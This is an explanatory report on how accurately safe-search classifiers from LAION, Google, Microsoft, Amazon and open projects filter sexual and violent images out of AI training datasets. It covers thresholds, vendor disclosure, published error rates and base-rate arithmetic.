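# How reliable are safe-search classifiers for filtering sexual and violent images out of datasets?

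## What are safe-search classifiers, and how are datasets filtered with them?

A safe-search classifier is a model that estimates whether an image is sexual, suggestive or violent. Search engines use these classifiers to keep explicit images out of their results, and websites use them to check what people upload. Dataset builders use them to remove or mark explicit images before anyone trains an AI model on the data. Google sells access to a classifier called SafeSearch, and Amazon sells one as part of its image-analysis service, Rekognition. Researchers have also released open classifiers, which anyone can download and run. Dataset papers mostly call the material these classifiers detect NSFW ("not safe for work"), a loose label that usually means sexual content and sometimes also violence.

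### Why image datasets need a filter

Most large image datasets start from the open web. LAION, a nonprofit research organisation, built one of the largest public ones from Common Crawl, an archive with copies of billions of web pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how software collected each image's address and its alt-text, the short description that web authors attach to a picture for blind readers. The software then dropped every pair in which the text did not match the picture well, which reduced about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. This filter tests only whether the text fits the picture, so a pornographic image with an accurate caption passes.

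In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined an earlier LAION set of about 414 million image-text pairs. Searches for harmless words such as "aunty" or "Nigerian" returned pictures from pornographic websites. Of the 34,516 pairs with "desi" (a word for South Asian people and things) in the caption, 34% also had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. This word-matching is crude, since "hot" can be non-sexual. The researchers also ran the count on words that had already returned explicit results, so the 34% can't be applied to the whole dataset. In all of LAION-5B, the builders' own classifier flagged 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million.

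One person looking at an image every second, day and night, would need about 185 years to get through LAION-5B. A large paid workforce could do it faster, but *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) cites research that found damage to the mental health of annotators who inspect such material.

### From search filters to open classifiers

Search engines had filters by the early 2000s, mainly for parents and schools, but they worked poorly. Google's filter blocked harmless White House and IBM pages, while pornographic images still appeared in results even for innocent queries. Programs that classified images by the amount of skin colour in them made errors because human skin tones vary and harmless images, such as baby photos, can also show a lot of skin.

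Cloud services followed. They return a grade for each of several categories in a customer's image. Amazon returns labels such as "Explicit Nudity" or "Graphic Violence" with a confidence score, and Google grades each category on a five-step scale from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY. Both companies charge for the service, and *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) points out that neither discloses enough about its models for outsiders to say how they work. These services were unsuitable for LAION, which wanted every tool behind its dataset to be open source, so Schuhmann and colleagues trained their own classifier.

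LAION's classifier works on embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding (768 numbers in the version LAION used). Images with similar content get similar embeddings, as do a picture and its caption. The classifier is a small three-layer network that takes an image's embedding, not the image itself, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It is trained on the embeddings of labeled images until explicit ones score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. LAION gathered these examples largely by searching an older dataset for images whose embeddings were close to those of keywords for categories such as "porn", "sexy" and "neutral", so the labels came mainly from CLIP rather than from human reviewers.

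The method takes little extra computation, because builders often compute embeddings anyway to check captions. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, part of the company's data-curation software, is a detector of this kind that runs directly after the embedding step. CLIP also makes it possible to build a detector without any training. The safety checker included with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares an image's embedding with those of 17 explicit concepts and flags the image if it is too close to any of them. Leu and colleagues note that the developers have not revealed the 17 concepts.

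NudeNet and Q16 are two other open classifiers. NudeNet draws a box around each body part it detects and gives it a confidence score. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), for instance, counts an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds at least one exposed part from a list of five with a confidence of 0.2 or more. Q16 also uses CLIP embeddings but covers a broader range of offensive content, including weapons and violence.

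### How to score a filter

A filter flags an image when its score or grade reaches a set threshold. Evaluators measure how good these decisions are by comparing them with reference labels, which are judgements of the same images from a more trustworthy source, ideally people. Suppose people have looked at 100 images and found 10 of them explicit, and a classifier then produces these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
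|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of images in the set that are explicit before filtering, here 10%. Recall is the share of explicit images that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are explicit, here 8 of 17, or 47%. If the builder lowers the threshold, the classifier flags more images of both kinds, so recall and the false positive rate both rise.

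A filter's precision, the share of flagged images that are actually explicit, depends heavily on how common explicit images are, and on the web they are uncommon. Before LAION settled on CLIP embeddings, it trained an EfficientNet classifier and tested it on 5,000 hand-checked images. The model caught 96.45% of the explicit images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. Explicit images made up three fifths of that test set, so precision was about 95%. At the same two rates, in a set of 1,000 web images of which 30 are explicit, the filter would catch 29 of the 30 and wrongly flag 77 harmless images. Precision would drop to 27%, meaning that nearly three of every four images removed would be harmless.

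Dataset builders can also estimate precision by checking a sample of what the filter removed. For *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents with their images, the builders checked 1,000 removed images by hand and judged 63.4% of them NSFW. They had discarded whole documents, including any harmless images in them, so the classifiers' own precision may have been higher. They found no NSFW images among 1,000 that they had kept, but a sample of this size cannot rule out a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 images in a set of 100 million.

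Recall is harder to measure because it requires a collection of explicit images with reliable labels. Leu and colleagues lacked a properly annotated collection, so their audit reported only false positives, not misses.

### Removing, tagging and setting thresholds

The simplest way to handle a flagged image is to remove it. Google's researchers did this for Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned web images. Birhane and colleagues quote their rule as excluding images that "trigger pornography or profanity detectors". For the larger successor, Conceptual 12M, they ran commercial Google services on both the images and the alt-text, according to *From Pixels to Prose* (2024). Someone who downloads such a dataset cannot see which images the detectors removed, or restore any removed by mistake.

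For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal content, but they kept potentially offensive images and tagged each with a published score. They wanted to encourage research on dataset curation, and they thought users should decide what to include based on their task. They also wrote that the filters were likely to miss some harmful images and would remove some harmless ones by mistake, and that cultures differ over what is offensive. They therefore warned users not to rely on the tags to produce a "production-ready" subset.

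The builders are more confident in an appendix to the same paper. They write that the tags catch almost all the unsafe results in their search tool, and that this gives confidence that a generative model trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. Researchers later found suspected child sexual abuse material in the set, which supports the paper's warning more than this assurance.

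When a dataset's images are tagged with scores, later users choose the threshold, and their choices differ. *Haste Makes Waste?* uses a cut-off of 0.2 on LAION's score, which it describes as conservative, and still keeps over 90% of the images in LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION-5B. Leu and colleagues counted an image as NSFW only if it scored above 0.7. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) excluded an image from its test set if either the tag in a revised LAION release or a human reviewer marked it as NSFW. NVIDIA advises looking at a sample of scores and calibrating the threshold for the intended use.

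A commercial service's labels can also be used to set the threshold of a free classifier. The dataset builder runs the commercial service on a sample, finds the cut-off at which the free classifier agrees with it well enough, and then runs only the free classifier on the full dataset. DataComp, a public benchmark for filtering methods, used Google's SafeSearch this way. This saves money, but comparing the two classifiers will not reveal any kinds of images that the commercial service consistently misses.

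### What builders disclose

Schuhmann and colleagues encouraged developers to state which subsets and tagged images they had used, for example in the model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a model). Recent papers on image generators seldom give that much detail. The data-filtering section of *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentions an "NSFW Filter" against sexual, violent and other offensive material, but does not name the classifier or give a threshold or the share of data removed. Its successor, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), is no more specific, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) lists "safety filtering" as a step between deduplication and scoring images for visual appeal. The filtering section of *JoyAI-Image* (2026) gives exact cut-offs for resolution and aesthetic quality, but its only mention of safety is the phrase "NSFW content exclusion".

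Other papers give slightly more detail. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) used unnamed detectors, then removed any images that resembled a few dozen collected examples of illegal or meaningless ones. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) cites a pretrained NSFW classifier but gives no threshold. *Mage-Flow* (2026) requires images to score 0.1 or less at every training stage, but its data section does not identify the classifier. Its filters, including those for blur, watermarks and duplicates, together cut about 10 billion image-text pairs to 1.3 billion, but the number removed by the NSFW filter is unknown.

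A filtering threshold means little without the classifier's name, because classifiers disagree widely. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports results for four classifiers on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.43% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. Depending on the classifier, "an NSFW filter" could have removed anywhere from about 96,000 to about a million images.

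Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *MONET*, which describes a public dataset of 104 million images. They combined two open classifiers, Falcon and Bumble, with one of their own, and report that the three together removed 1.19 million images from a pool of about 120 million, or 1%. This percentage can't be used as an estimate for the web at large, because they had already dropped images with low aesthetic scores and limited the LAION portion to a version that LAION had revised for safety. They publish Bumble's score for every remaining image so that users can apply a stricter cut-off. They tuned their own classifier's threshold by hand and took Bumble's from its developers, but they don't give the numerical values.

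Commercial developers are not much more open about training data in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last place with 14 points. None of the indicators specifically concerns image filters, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how open companies are about them.

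None of the nine recent accounts of training-data filtering (the eight above and *Haste Makes Waste?*) names a commercial safe-search service, though an unnamed filter could be one. Some older work does name such services. *From Pixels to Prose* describes a 2024 caption dataset whose builders sent all their data through Google's Gemini service and checked part of it with Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compares an image's fingerprint with those of known illegal images. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's own report on an image generator, states that the company removed "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images", but its description of the filtering does not mention whether SafeSearch was used.

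## How are commercial safe-search labels produced?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon keep their classifiers on their own servers, so much of what outsiders know about the labels comes from the vendors' documentation.

### One image through SafeSearch

A customer of Google's SafeSearch uploads an image, or gives its web address, and requests "SAFE_SEARCH_DETECTION". According to Google's *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* (Robinson, 2016), a neural network then computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and the service converts each score into one of five likelihood labels, returning only the labels.

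The table below shows the sample response from *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, Google Cloud's current customer guide. The last column paraphrases the definitions Google Cloud gives programmers.

| Category | Label in the sample | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | UNLIKELY | Nudity, sexual activity, pornographic pictures or cartoons |
| Racy | POSSIBLE | Skimpy or see-through clothing, nudity with the key parts covered, provocative poses, close-ups of intimate areas |
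| Violence | LIKELY | Death, serious harm or injury to people |
| Medical | VERY_UNLIKELY | "a medical image", with no further detail |
| Spoof | VERY_UNLIKELY | Images that someone has altered to look funny or offensive |

Google grades each category separately, so a dataset builder has to choose which ones to filter on. The sample image would pass a filter for adult content but fail one for violence. Medical and spoof images need not be sexual or violent, so removing every image graded POSSIBLE or higher in any category could also remove memes and textbook illustrations.

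The definitions give examples of what a category "may" contain, but no rule for deciding cases. They do not settle whether a photo of a woman breastfeeding is adult, racy or neither.

### Google's account from 2016

Robinson interviewed an engineer who worked on the SafeSearch models about what each category should catch. The interview is more detailed than the current definitions, but it describes a model that Google has since replaced. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list a SafeSearch upgrade in February 2020 and the announcement of another new model in December 2024. The 2016 version also had no racy category, which Google introduced as a test feature in December 2017 and made generally available in April 2018.

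Google trained the adult classifier to separate pornographic from non-pornographic images. It typically rated sex, nudity and pornographic cartoons LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY, and people in swimsuits UNLIKELY or VERY_UNLIKELY. Today a swimsuit photo could be rated not adult but still racy, because the racy category covers skimpy clothing. Filtering a dataset on both categories will therefore probably remove more beach and fashion photos than filtering on adult alone.

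Robinson also wrote that Google had trained the classifier not to flag nudity in a medical, scientific, educational or artistic context. She gave no error rate for such images. The current definition of adult content includes nudity without mentioning these exceptions. Dataset builders who want to keep paintings or anatomical drawings would have to test the claim themselves.

The violence category covered killing, shooting, blood and gore. A plain picture of a gun or a knife did not count. Robinson's example was rated UNLIKELY, while a picture of soldiers with a pointed rifle was rated POSSIBLE. The "medical" category covered graphic material such as open wounds and severe symptoms of disease, so an ordinary photo of an operating room did not qualify, though it might under the broader current wording.

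Google's engineers also had a debugging tool that produced a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the network's result. On a swimsuit photo graded VERY_UNLIKELY for adult content, the heatmap highlighted the swimsuit. SafeSearch customers get no heatmap with their labels, so someone building a dataset who finds a harmless picture among the flagged ones has to guess what caused the error.

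Robinson's advice on thresholds still applies to the current grades. Customers who want high precision should remove only images graded VERY_LIKELY. Those who want high recall should flag everything graded POSSIBLE or above and have people review it. Review may be feasible for one website's uploads, but flagging just 1% of a billion-image dataset would leave 10 million images to check. Deleting them unreviewed would lose the harmless images among them. Robinson wrote that SafeSearch returned "very few" false positives but gave no number.

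### What the five grades leave out

In its programmers' reference, *Cloud Vision V1 API*, Google describes the grades as a "bucketized" form of likelihood that should keep results "highly stable" when it upgrades the model. If a new model generally gives higher scores than the old one, Google can raise the cut-offs between grades so that customers don't have to change their own settings.

Grades are convenient, but they give the dataset builder less control than scores would. Five grades allow only four thresholds, apart from flagging everything. Suppose that on a builder's own test images, flagging at LIKELY catches 85% of the explicit images and 1% of the harmless ones, while flagging at POSSIBLE catches 95% and 8%. There is no threshold between these two, so the builder would need the underlying scores to look for a compromise, perhaps 90% and 3%.

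Images with the same grade also cannot be ranked against each other. A dataset builder with enough staff to check 10,000 images would get the most from checking those closest to the cut-off, but all images graded POSSIBLE look equally doubtful. The grades also have no numerical meaning. Google Cloud defines LIKELY as "It is likely" and does not state the score at which that grade begins or how many of the images with that grade are explicit.

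Older versions of the interface also had numeric fields. One Google Cloud reference page still lists six, all marked obsolete, each ranging from 0 ("not confident") to 1 ("very confident"). Five correspond to the current categories, and the sixth is an NSFW confidence, which has no likelihood label. The page describes the adult field as "Confidence of adult_score", so it is unclear whether the number was the network's score or a measure of how far to trust that score. The page gives no example values and doesn't explain how the numbers relate to the likelihood labels, so it can't be used to work out Google's cut-offs.

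### Microsoft's scores and severity levels

Microsoft's Image Analysis service checks images for three categories, which Microsoft defines as follows: adult images are explicitly sexual, racy images are sexually suggestive, and gory images show blood or gore. For each category, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no answer. A picture of a beating without blood fits none of the three, so "gory" is narrower than Google's "violence".

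Customers can ignore the yes-or-no answer and apply their own threshold to the score. They may have to, because Microsoft's guide does not give the cut-off behind the answer. 2JK (2021) reported in *Azure computer vision and text moderation scoring criteria*, a question on Microsoft's user forum, that a picture of a flag scored above 0.8 for racy and above 0.7 for adult, yet both answers were "false". If this one report is accurate, either the cut-off for racy was above 0.8 or the answer did not depend on the score alone.

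Microsoft's newer service, Azure AI Content Safety, has no yes-or-no answer or fine-grained score for images. It has categories for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, and it rates an image 0, 2, 4 or 6 in each. Microsoft describes the ratings for sexual images roughly as follows:

- **0 (safe):** hugging, or kissing without nudity
- **2 (low):** suggestive behavior
- **4 (medium):** erotic or pornographic scenes without visible penetration
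- **6 (high):** detailed depictions of sexual organs and sexual acts

For violence, the level rises mainly with the amount of gore. The examples for the low level include pictures of ISIS and al-Qaeda flags, so a strict filter could remove news photos in which nobody is hurt.

Google's label gives the likelihood that an image belongs to a category, while Microsoft's rates how serious the consequences of showing the image would be. A clear photo of a suggestive pose could get VERY_LIKELY for racy from Google, but it should get a low severity rating from Microsoft, however high the model's confidence. Dataset builders therefore can't translate a threshold from one service to the other by matching the middle grades.

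### Amazon's hierarchy of labels

Amazon's Rekognition returns specific labels in up to three levels, according to *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Each label comes with a confidence value from 0 to 100, as described on AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference page.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Explicit Nudity | Exposed Female Nipple |
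| Explicit | Explicit Sexual Activity | none |
| Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing | Non-Explicit Nudity | Exposed Male Nipple |
| Swimwear or Underwear | Female Swimwear or Underwear | none |
| Violence | Graphic Violence | Blood & Gore |
| Violence | Weapons | none |

The lower-level labels let a dataset builder remove gore and keep pictures of weapons. Filtering on the top-level Violence label removes both, whereas Google's 2016 model was not supposed to flag plain pictures of weapons. The hierarchy also classes a woman's bare nipple as explicit, but not a man's.

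By default, Rekognition returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50. A dataset builder who stores these results and later wants a stricter filter that also removes images with labels at 30 or 40 has to run the images through the service again.

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* warns that the service does not detect whether an image contains illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. AWS also does not present it as an exhaustive filter of offensive content. The service is more likely to miss inappropriate content in images smaller than 320 by 240 pixels, so a dataset builder who shrinks images to save storage should run the classifier before resizing them.

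A label's meaning can change when the vendor reorganizes its labels. In February 2024, AWS added 26 labels, went from two levels to three, and began to identify animated and illustrated content (AWS, 2024). "Explicit Nudity" had been the top-level label for all explicit sexual material, but it became a second-level label, next to a separate one for sexual activity. An old script that looks for "Explicit Nudity" would still run, but it could miss an image labeled only as sexual activity. AWS published a conversion table so that customers could update their software.

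### Which services are still available

Google still documents SafeSearch as a current feature. AWS does not list Rekognition in *Services in Sunset*, its list of services it is closing. However, AWS (2026) closed Rekognition's batch image moderation to new customers on April 30, 2026. *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* directs them to the ordinary image interface, which they can still use for large collections by writing their own software around it.

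Microsoft will shut down Image Analysis on September 25, 2028. *Computer Vision retires in September* (2026), a post by the consultancy Braintree, lists five older versions whose support ended on September 13, 2026. Version 3.2, which Microsoft's guide to adult-content detection covers, continues until 2028. Microsoft will also close an older product, Content Moderator, by February 2027, and its *Content Moderator documentation* names Content Safety as the replacement.

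Content Safety returns one of four severity levels instead of the score between 0 and 1 that Image Analysis returns. A builder who switches to Content Safety therefore can't reuse the old thresholds, and the new filter will not remove the same images as the old one.

### What the vendors do not disclose

None of the documentation described above would allow an outsider to reconstruct how a vendor made its classifier or how often it errs.

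| | Google SafeSearch | Microsoft's two services | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Annotators and their instructions | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Cut-offs | Not given | Not given | Default of 50, which customers can change |
| Error rates by group | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Notice of model changes | Release notes without error rates | No version history in the guides | Version number in each response |

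Classifiers tend to make more mistakes on images unlike those they were trained on. If a vendor trained mostly on recent photographs, its labels for scanned comics or old paintings are probably less reliable, but customers can't find out whether it did. They also can't rule out that the vendor trained on a public test set, which would inflate the classifier's score on that set.

Someone had to decide which training images counted as "provocative", and people disagree about that. The vendor's written instructions to annotators would show how it settled borderline cases. Hive, a smaller moderation company, publishes many such rules. Its *Visual Moderation* counts unclothed mannequins, yoga pants, and unclothed babies or toddlers as clean. Google's definitions do not cover unclothed babies or toddlers. A dataset builder would want to know how a classifier labels such images before treating "clean"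 images as safe to publish.

A dataset builder who doesn't know the cut-offs two services use can't tell whether the services disagree about what an image shows or only about how much evidence is enough to flag it. If they disagree about what the images show, that is a reason to look at the images, but a disagreement about evidence may disappear with a different cut-off.

Vendors have mostly published relative improvements in error rates rather than the rates themselves. AWS (2019) announced a 68% lower false positive rate and a 36% lower rate of misses for nudity and suggestive content. A 68% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.2% or from 1% to 0.32%, which would leave 32,000 or 3,200 wrong removals per million harmless images. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images* (2021) announced another significant reduction in false positives but gave no percentage.

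Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Content Safety argues that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because results depend on the customer's data and purpose. This is a fair point about precision, which changes with the base rate, but it is a weaker reason for publishing no figures, since recall and false positive rates on a well-described set of test images would still help customers choose between services.

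Microsoft and AWS both tell customers to measure accuracy on their own data. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 images per category. That is enough to expose a very poor filter, but a service that catches all 50 explicit test images could still miss nearly 6% of such images overall, which would leave almost 60,000 in a dataset with a million explicit images. Filtering billions of training images without review is also very different from the uses Microsoft lists, which are all online platforms such as shops, games and news sites. Microsoft recommends the service as a support for human judgment, not as a fully automated process.

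A filter can change who appears in a dataset if its error rates differ between groups of people. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless photos of women and 4% of harmless photos of men. A dataset builder who started with a million of each would lose 80,000 photos of women and 40,000 of men. The overall false positive rate of 6% would not show this difference. Microsoft advises customers to compare performance across demographic groups and regions, but it does not publish such a comparison.

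On December 19, 2024, Google announced a new SafeSearch model. Customers had 90 days to try it before it became the default, and another 90 days in which they could still request the old one. Google said the change was meant "to improve quality" but did not describe what would change. In the Google developer forum thread *Cloud Vision model change*, a customer asked for the exact date of a planned switch and was told that Google discloses updates only in the release notes.

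On that schedule, a builder who filtered half a dataset in February 2025 and the other half in April with the default settings would have used two different classifiers. By late June, the first would no longer have been available to check the earlier results. The difference may be large. In HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), SafeSearch flagged 17 of 552 images in February 2025 and 436 of the same images a year later, although the test can't establish that the new model was the cause. Amazon's responses include the model version, so a builder can store it with each label. Google's sample response has no such field, so SafeSearch users should at least record the date and model setting of each request.

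## How often are commercial labels wrong?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon do not publish error rates, so dataset builders depend on figures from outsiders who ran labeled images through the services. Few people have done this with sexual images. In two tests from 2025 and 2026, the services caught between 96% and 99% of pornographic images. There is less evidence on how many harmless images they flag. The results range from under 3% to almost 80%, depending on the images, the threshold and the year.

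### Tests on pornography and nudity

In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their own moderation system with commercial ones, using 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images from ToViLaG, a research dataset. They counted an image as flagged if any relevant score was above 0.5. Amazon's Rekognition caught 98.6% of the pornographic images, and Microsoft's Content Moderator caught 96.9%. The paper does not list false positive rates, but its other figures imply roughly 10% for Amazon and 7% for Microsoft. Microsoft is about to close Content Moderator, so its result will soon matter less to dataset builders.

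The same test included an open classifier that Yahoo released in 2016. It sorted 93.0% of the 2,000 images correctly, compared with 94.4% for Amazon and 95.2% for Microsoft. The images are probably too easy to show much about how the services differ, since a free model nearly a decade old scored almost as well.

*Old Tricks, New Models*, a newer study, tested three services on 1,000 pornographic images from LSPD, a research collection of more than 500,000 pornographic and ordinary images. Google's SafeSearch flagged 98.5% of them, Amazon's Rekognition 96.2% and OpenAI's free moderation service 91.2%. The study counted an image as flagged by SafeSearch if it was rated LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY in at least one of the categories considered. For Rekognition, any label was enough, so a pornographic image labeled only "Swimwear or Underwear" would have counted as caught. If the SafeSearch categories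 included racy, a filter on the adult category alone might catch fewer than 98.5%.

This test had no harmless images, so it could not measure the false positive rate. A service that flagged every image would have scored 100%.

An older evaluation found more errors. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reprints results for Amazon and Microsoft that AlDahoul, Tan and three other researchers published in 2023. The table shows each service's accuracy, the share of all images it sorted correctly. Both companies have changed their services since, so the figures describe earlier versions.

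| Type of image | Nude or pornographic | Normal | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 400 | 400 | 84% | 87% |
| Cartoons | 400 | 500 | 97% | 97% |
| Sketches | 500 | 500 | 93% | 81% |

The 2024 paper gives no thresholds for the two services and does not separate misses from false positives. Since half of the photos were nudes, an accuracy of 84% means that Amazon's miss rate and false positive rate add up to 32%. Amazon could have missed 2% of the nudes and flagged 30% of the normal photos, or the reverse. The "recall" values the paper lists for both services are identical to their accuracy, so they are probably averages over nude and normal images rather than the share of nudes each service caught.

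The photos may have been harder because they show naked people in ordinary places such as forests, beaches and supermarkets. OpenAI's moderation service caught 67% of the nude photos in the 2024 paper, compared with 93% of the pornographic cartoons in that paper and 91% of the LSPD pornography in *Old Tricks, New Models*. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, but the lower figure for nude photos is consistent with the service's category being called "sexual", since a naked person in a supermarket is not necessarily doing anything sexual. Recall figures for pornography may therefore overstate how much of the nudity in a dataset a classifier would remove.

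General-purpose AI models did better on the same photos. AlDahoul and colleagues found that GPT-4o sorted 96% of them correctly and flagged none of the 400 normal ones. But the comparison favors GPT-4o because the researchers gave it categories that matched the dataset ("nude", "porn", "naked", "sex" and "normal"), while Amazon and Microsoft applied their own definitions.

According to the Pulitzer Center, the Guardian also tested tools from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2023, but to examine how they treat women and men, not to measure overall error rates.

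Image quality can affect the labels too. *Old Tricks, New Models* found that simple changes to an image's color or sharpness made all three services pass some pornographic images they had previously flagged. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) showed that random noise could make Google's service describe a photo of a teapot as "biology". *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reported similar problems with rotated pictures. Both of these older papers tested Google's general labels, not its SafeSearch grades. AWS warns that Rekognition misses more in small images, but neither the 2017 paper nor *Old Tricks, New Models* tested the effect of shrinking an image.

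### Errors in the reference labels

Some apparent misses are labeling errors in the test set. Bao and colleagues ran all 8,595 images of ToViLaG's pornography test set through their own system, which classified 82 as normal. Team members looked at these 82 and concluded that 62 were normal, or at least not pornographic. The dataset includes stills from pornographic videos, and some show nothing explicit.

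The 62 images are about 7 in every 1,000. The true number of wrong labels may be higher, because the team reviewed only images that its system had passed. According to *Old Tricks, New Models*, ToViLaG took its pornographic images from LSPD, so the newer test probably has similar errors. In that case, about half of Google's 15 misses might be labeling errors, while most of Amazon's 38 would still be misses. However, the reviewers had a stake in the result, because every label they corrected made their own system look better.

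The shared source also means the two recent tests are not independent. If LSPD contained little of some kind of pornography, such as old scanned magazines, neither test would reveal a classifier's weakness on it.

Human labels are not always reliable either. *Old Tricks, New Models* cites evidence of mislabeled images in UnsafeBench, a benchmark with 11 categories of unsafe content.

### The same images a year apart

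HUMAN Protocol runs a platform where workers label image datasets that other people upload. It used SafeSearch to screen the uploads for anything the workers should not see. In February 2025, its testers ran 552 images through the service, nearly all ordinary pictures of mice from a public dataset. They added three sensitive images: a violent scene between people, a provocative adult picture and a gun being fired. They counted an image as flagged if SafeSearch graded it POSSIBLE or higher in any of its five categories. A year later they repeated the test with the same images and settings.

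SafeSearch flagged 17 images in 2025, 15 of them wrongly. In 2026 it flagged 436, and 435 of these were harmless. The false positive rate had risen from 2.7% to 79%. HUMAN Protocol lists the wrong flags by category:

| Category | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Racy | 5 | 366 |
| Medical | 0 | 43 |
| Violence | 9 | 18 |
| Spoof | 0 | 8 |
| Adult | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 435 |

SafeSearch also caught fewer of the sensitive images. It flagged the provocative picture both times and the violent scene only in 2025, and it never graded the gunshot as violence. Three images are far too few to estimate recall, but the violent scene shows that a label can change from flagged to not flagged as well as the reverse.

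The test appeared as a guest post on a company blog, and pictures of mice are a very narrow sample. A classifier could get much worse on mice while getting better on people. The original report, HUMAN Protocol's *Evaluating Google Cloud Vision for Image Moderation* (2025), also differs slightly from the 2026 post. It gives the sample size as 500 images instead of 552, and it states that SafeSearch detected the sensitive images, but according to the 2026 post it detected two out of three. Both report the same 15 false positives.

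The testers' rule for flagging was also about as broad as possible. The 2026 post does not say how many mice SafeSearch graded LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY. If most of them had only moved from UNLIKELY to POSSIBLE, a dataset builder who flags only images graded LIKELY or higher would have noticed little change. A builder who filters only on the adult category might not have noticed any, since the post lists no wrong flags for adult in 2026. But the post does not explain how the testers counted an image that SafeSearch flagged in two categories.

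The cause is unknown. Google had scheduled a switch to a new SafeSearch model between the two runs, which could explain the result, but so could a later update or a difference between the runs that the testers did not notice. The 98.5% recall that *Old Tricks, New Models* reports for Google in 2026 is consistent with the mouse test, because a service that flags too many harmless images can still catch nearly all pornography.

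*Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites earlier research by the same team, which found that providers of cloud vision services did not adequately tell developers how the services were changing. Programmers lost working time as a result.

For a dataset, an unannounced change can do more lasting damage. Suppose a builder filters a million mouse photos from a European archive in February 2025 and a million from an American archive a year later, using the same script. At HUMAN Protocol's rates, the filter would remove about 27,000 European photos and 792,000 American ones, leaving almost five times as many European photos as American ones. A later user could easily mistake this imbalance for a difference between the archives.

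The builder would probably notice a jump this large. A rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 4% is harder to spot, because the second batch might contain more borderline images. If the service starts missing more explicit images, it flags a smaller share of the batch, which makes the batch look cleaner than it is.

### From a test set to a billion images

Even a filter with low error rates makes millions of mistakes on a web-sized dataset. The next table shows the results for a billion images, using a hypothetical filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. The columns compare base rates of 3%, which is the share that LAION's classifier flagged in LAION-5B, and 0.3%.

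| | 3% of images are explicit | 0.3% of images are explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images | 30 million | 3 million |
| Caught | 28.5 million | 2.85 million |
| Missed | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Harmless images | 970 million | 997 million |
| Wrongly flagged | 19.4 million | 19.9 million |
| Precision | about 60% | about 12.5% |

The number of misses falls in proportion to the base rate, but the number of wrong flags hardly changes, because almost all of the images are harmless in both cases. Four of every ten images the filter removes are harmless at a base rate of 3%, compared with seven of every eight at 0.3%. About one in 630 of the remaining images would be explicit at a base rate of 3%, and about one in 6,500 at 0.3%.

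The calculation works for any filter. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Researchers often test classifiers on balanced sets, in which half of the images are explicit. On these sets, *b* is 0.5 and the illustrative filter has a precision of 98%.

Precision drops even further with the rates from the test by Bao and colleagues, in which Amazon's service had a precision of 90% and Microsoft's 93%. If their recall and approximate false positive rates stayed the same on web data where 3% of images are harmful, their precision would be about 23% and 30%. Amazon's service would wrongly flag some 97 million of the 970 million harmless images, and Microsoft's about 68 million. A dataset builder could reduce these false flags by setting the threshold above 0.5, but would then miss more harmful images.

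Accuracy is an even less useful guide than precision. At a base rate of 0.3%, the illustrative filter sorts 98% of the images correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right more often, 99.7% of the time.

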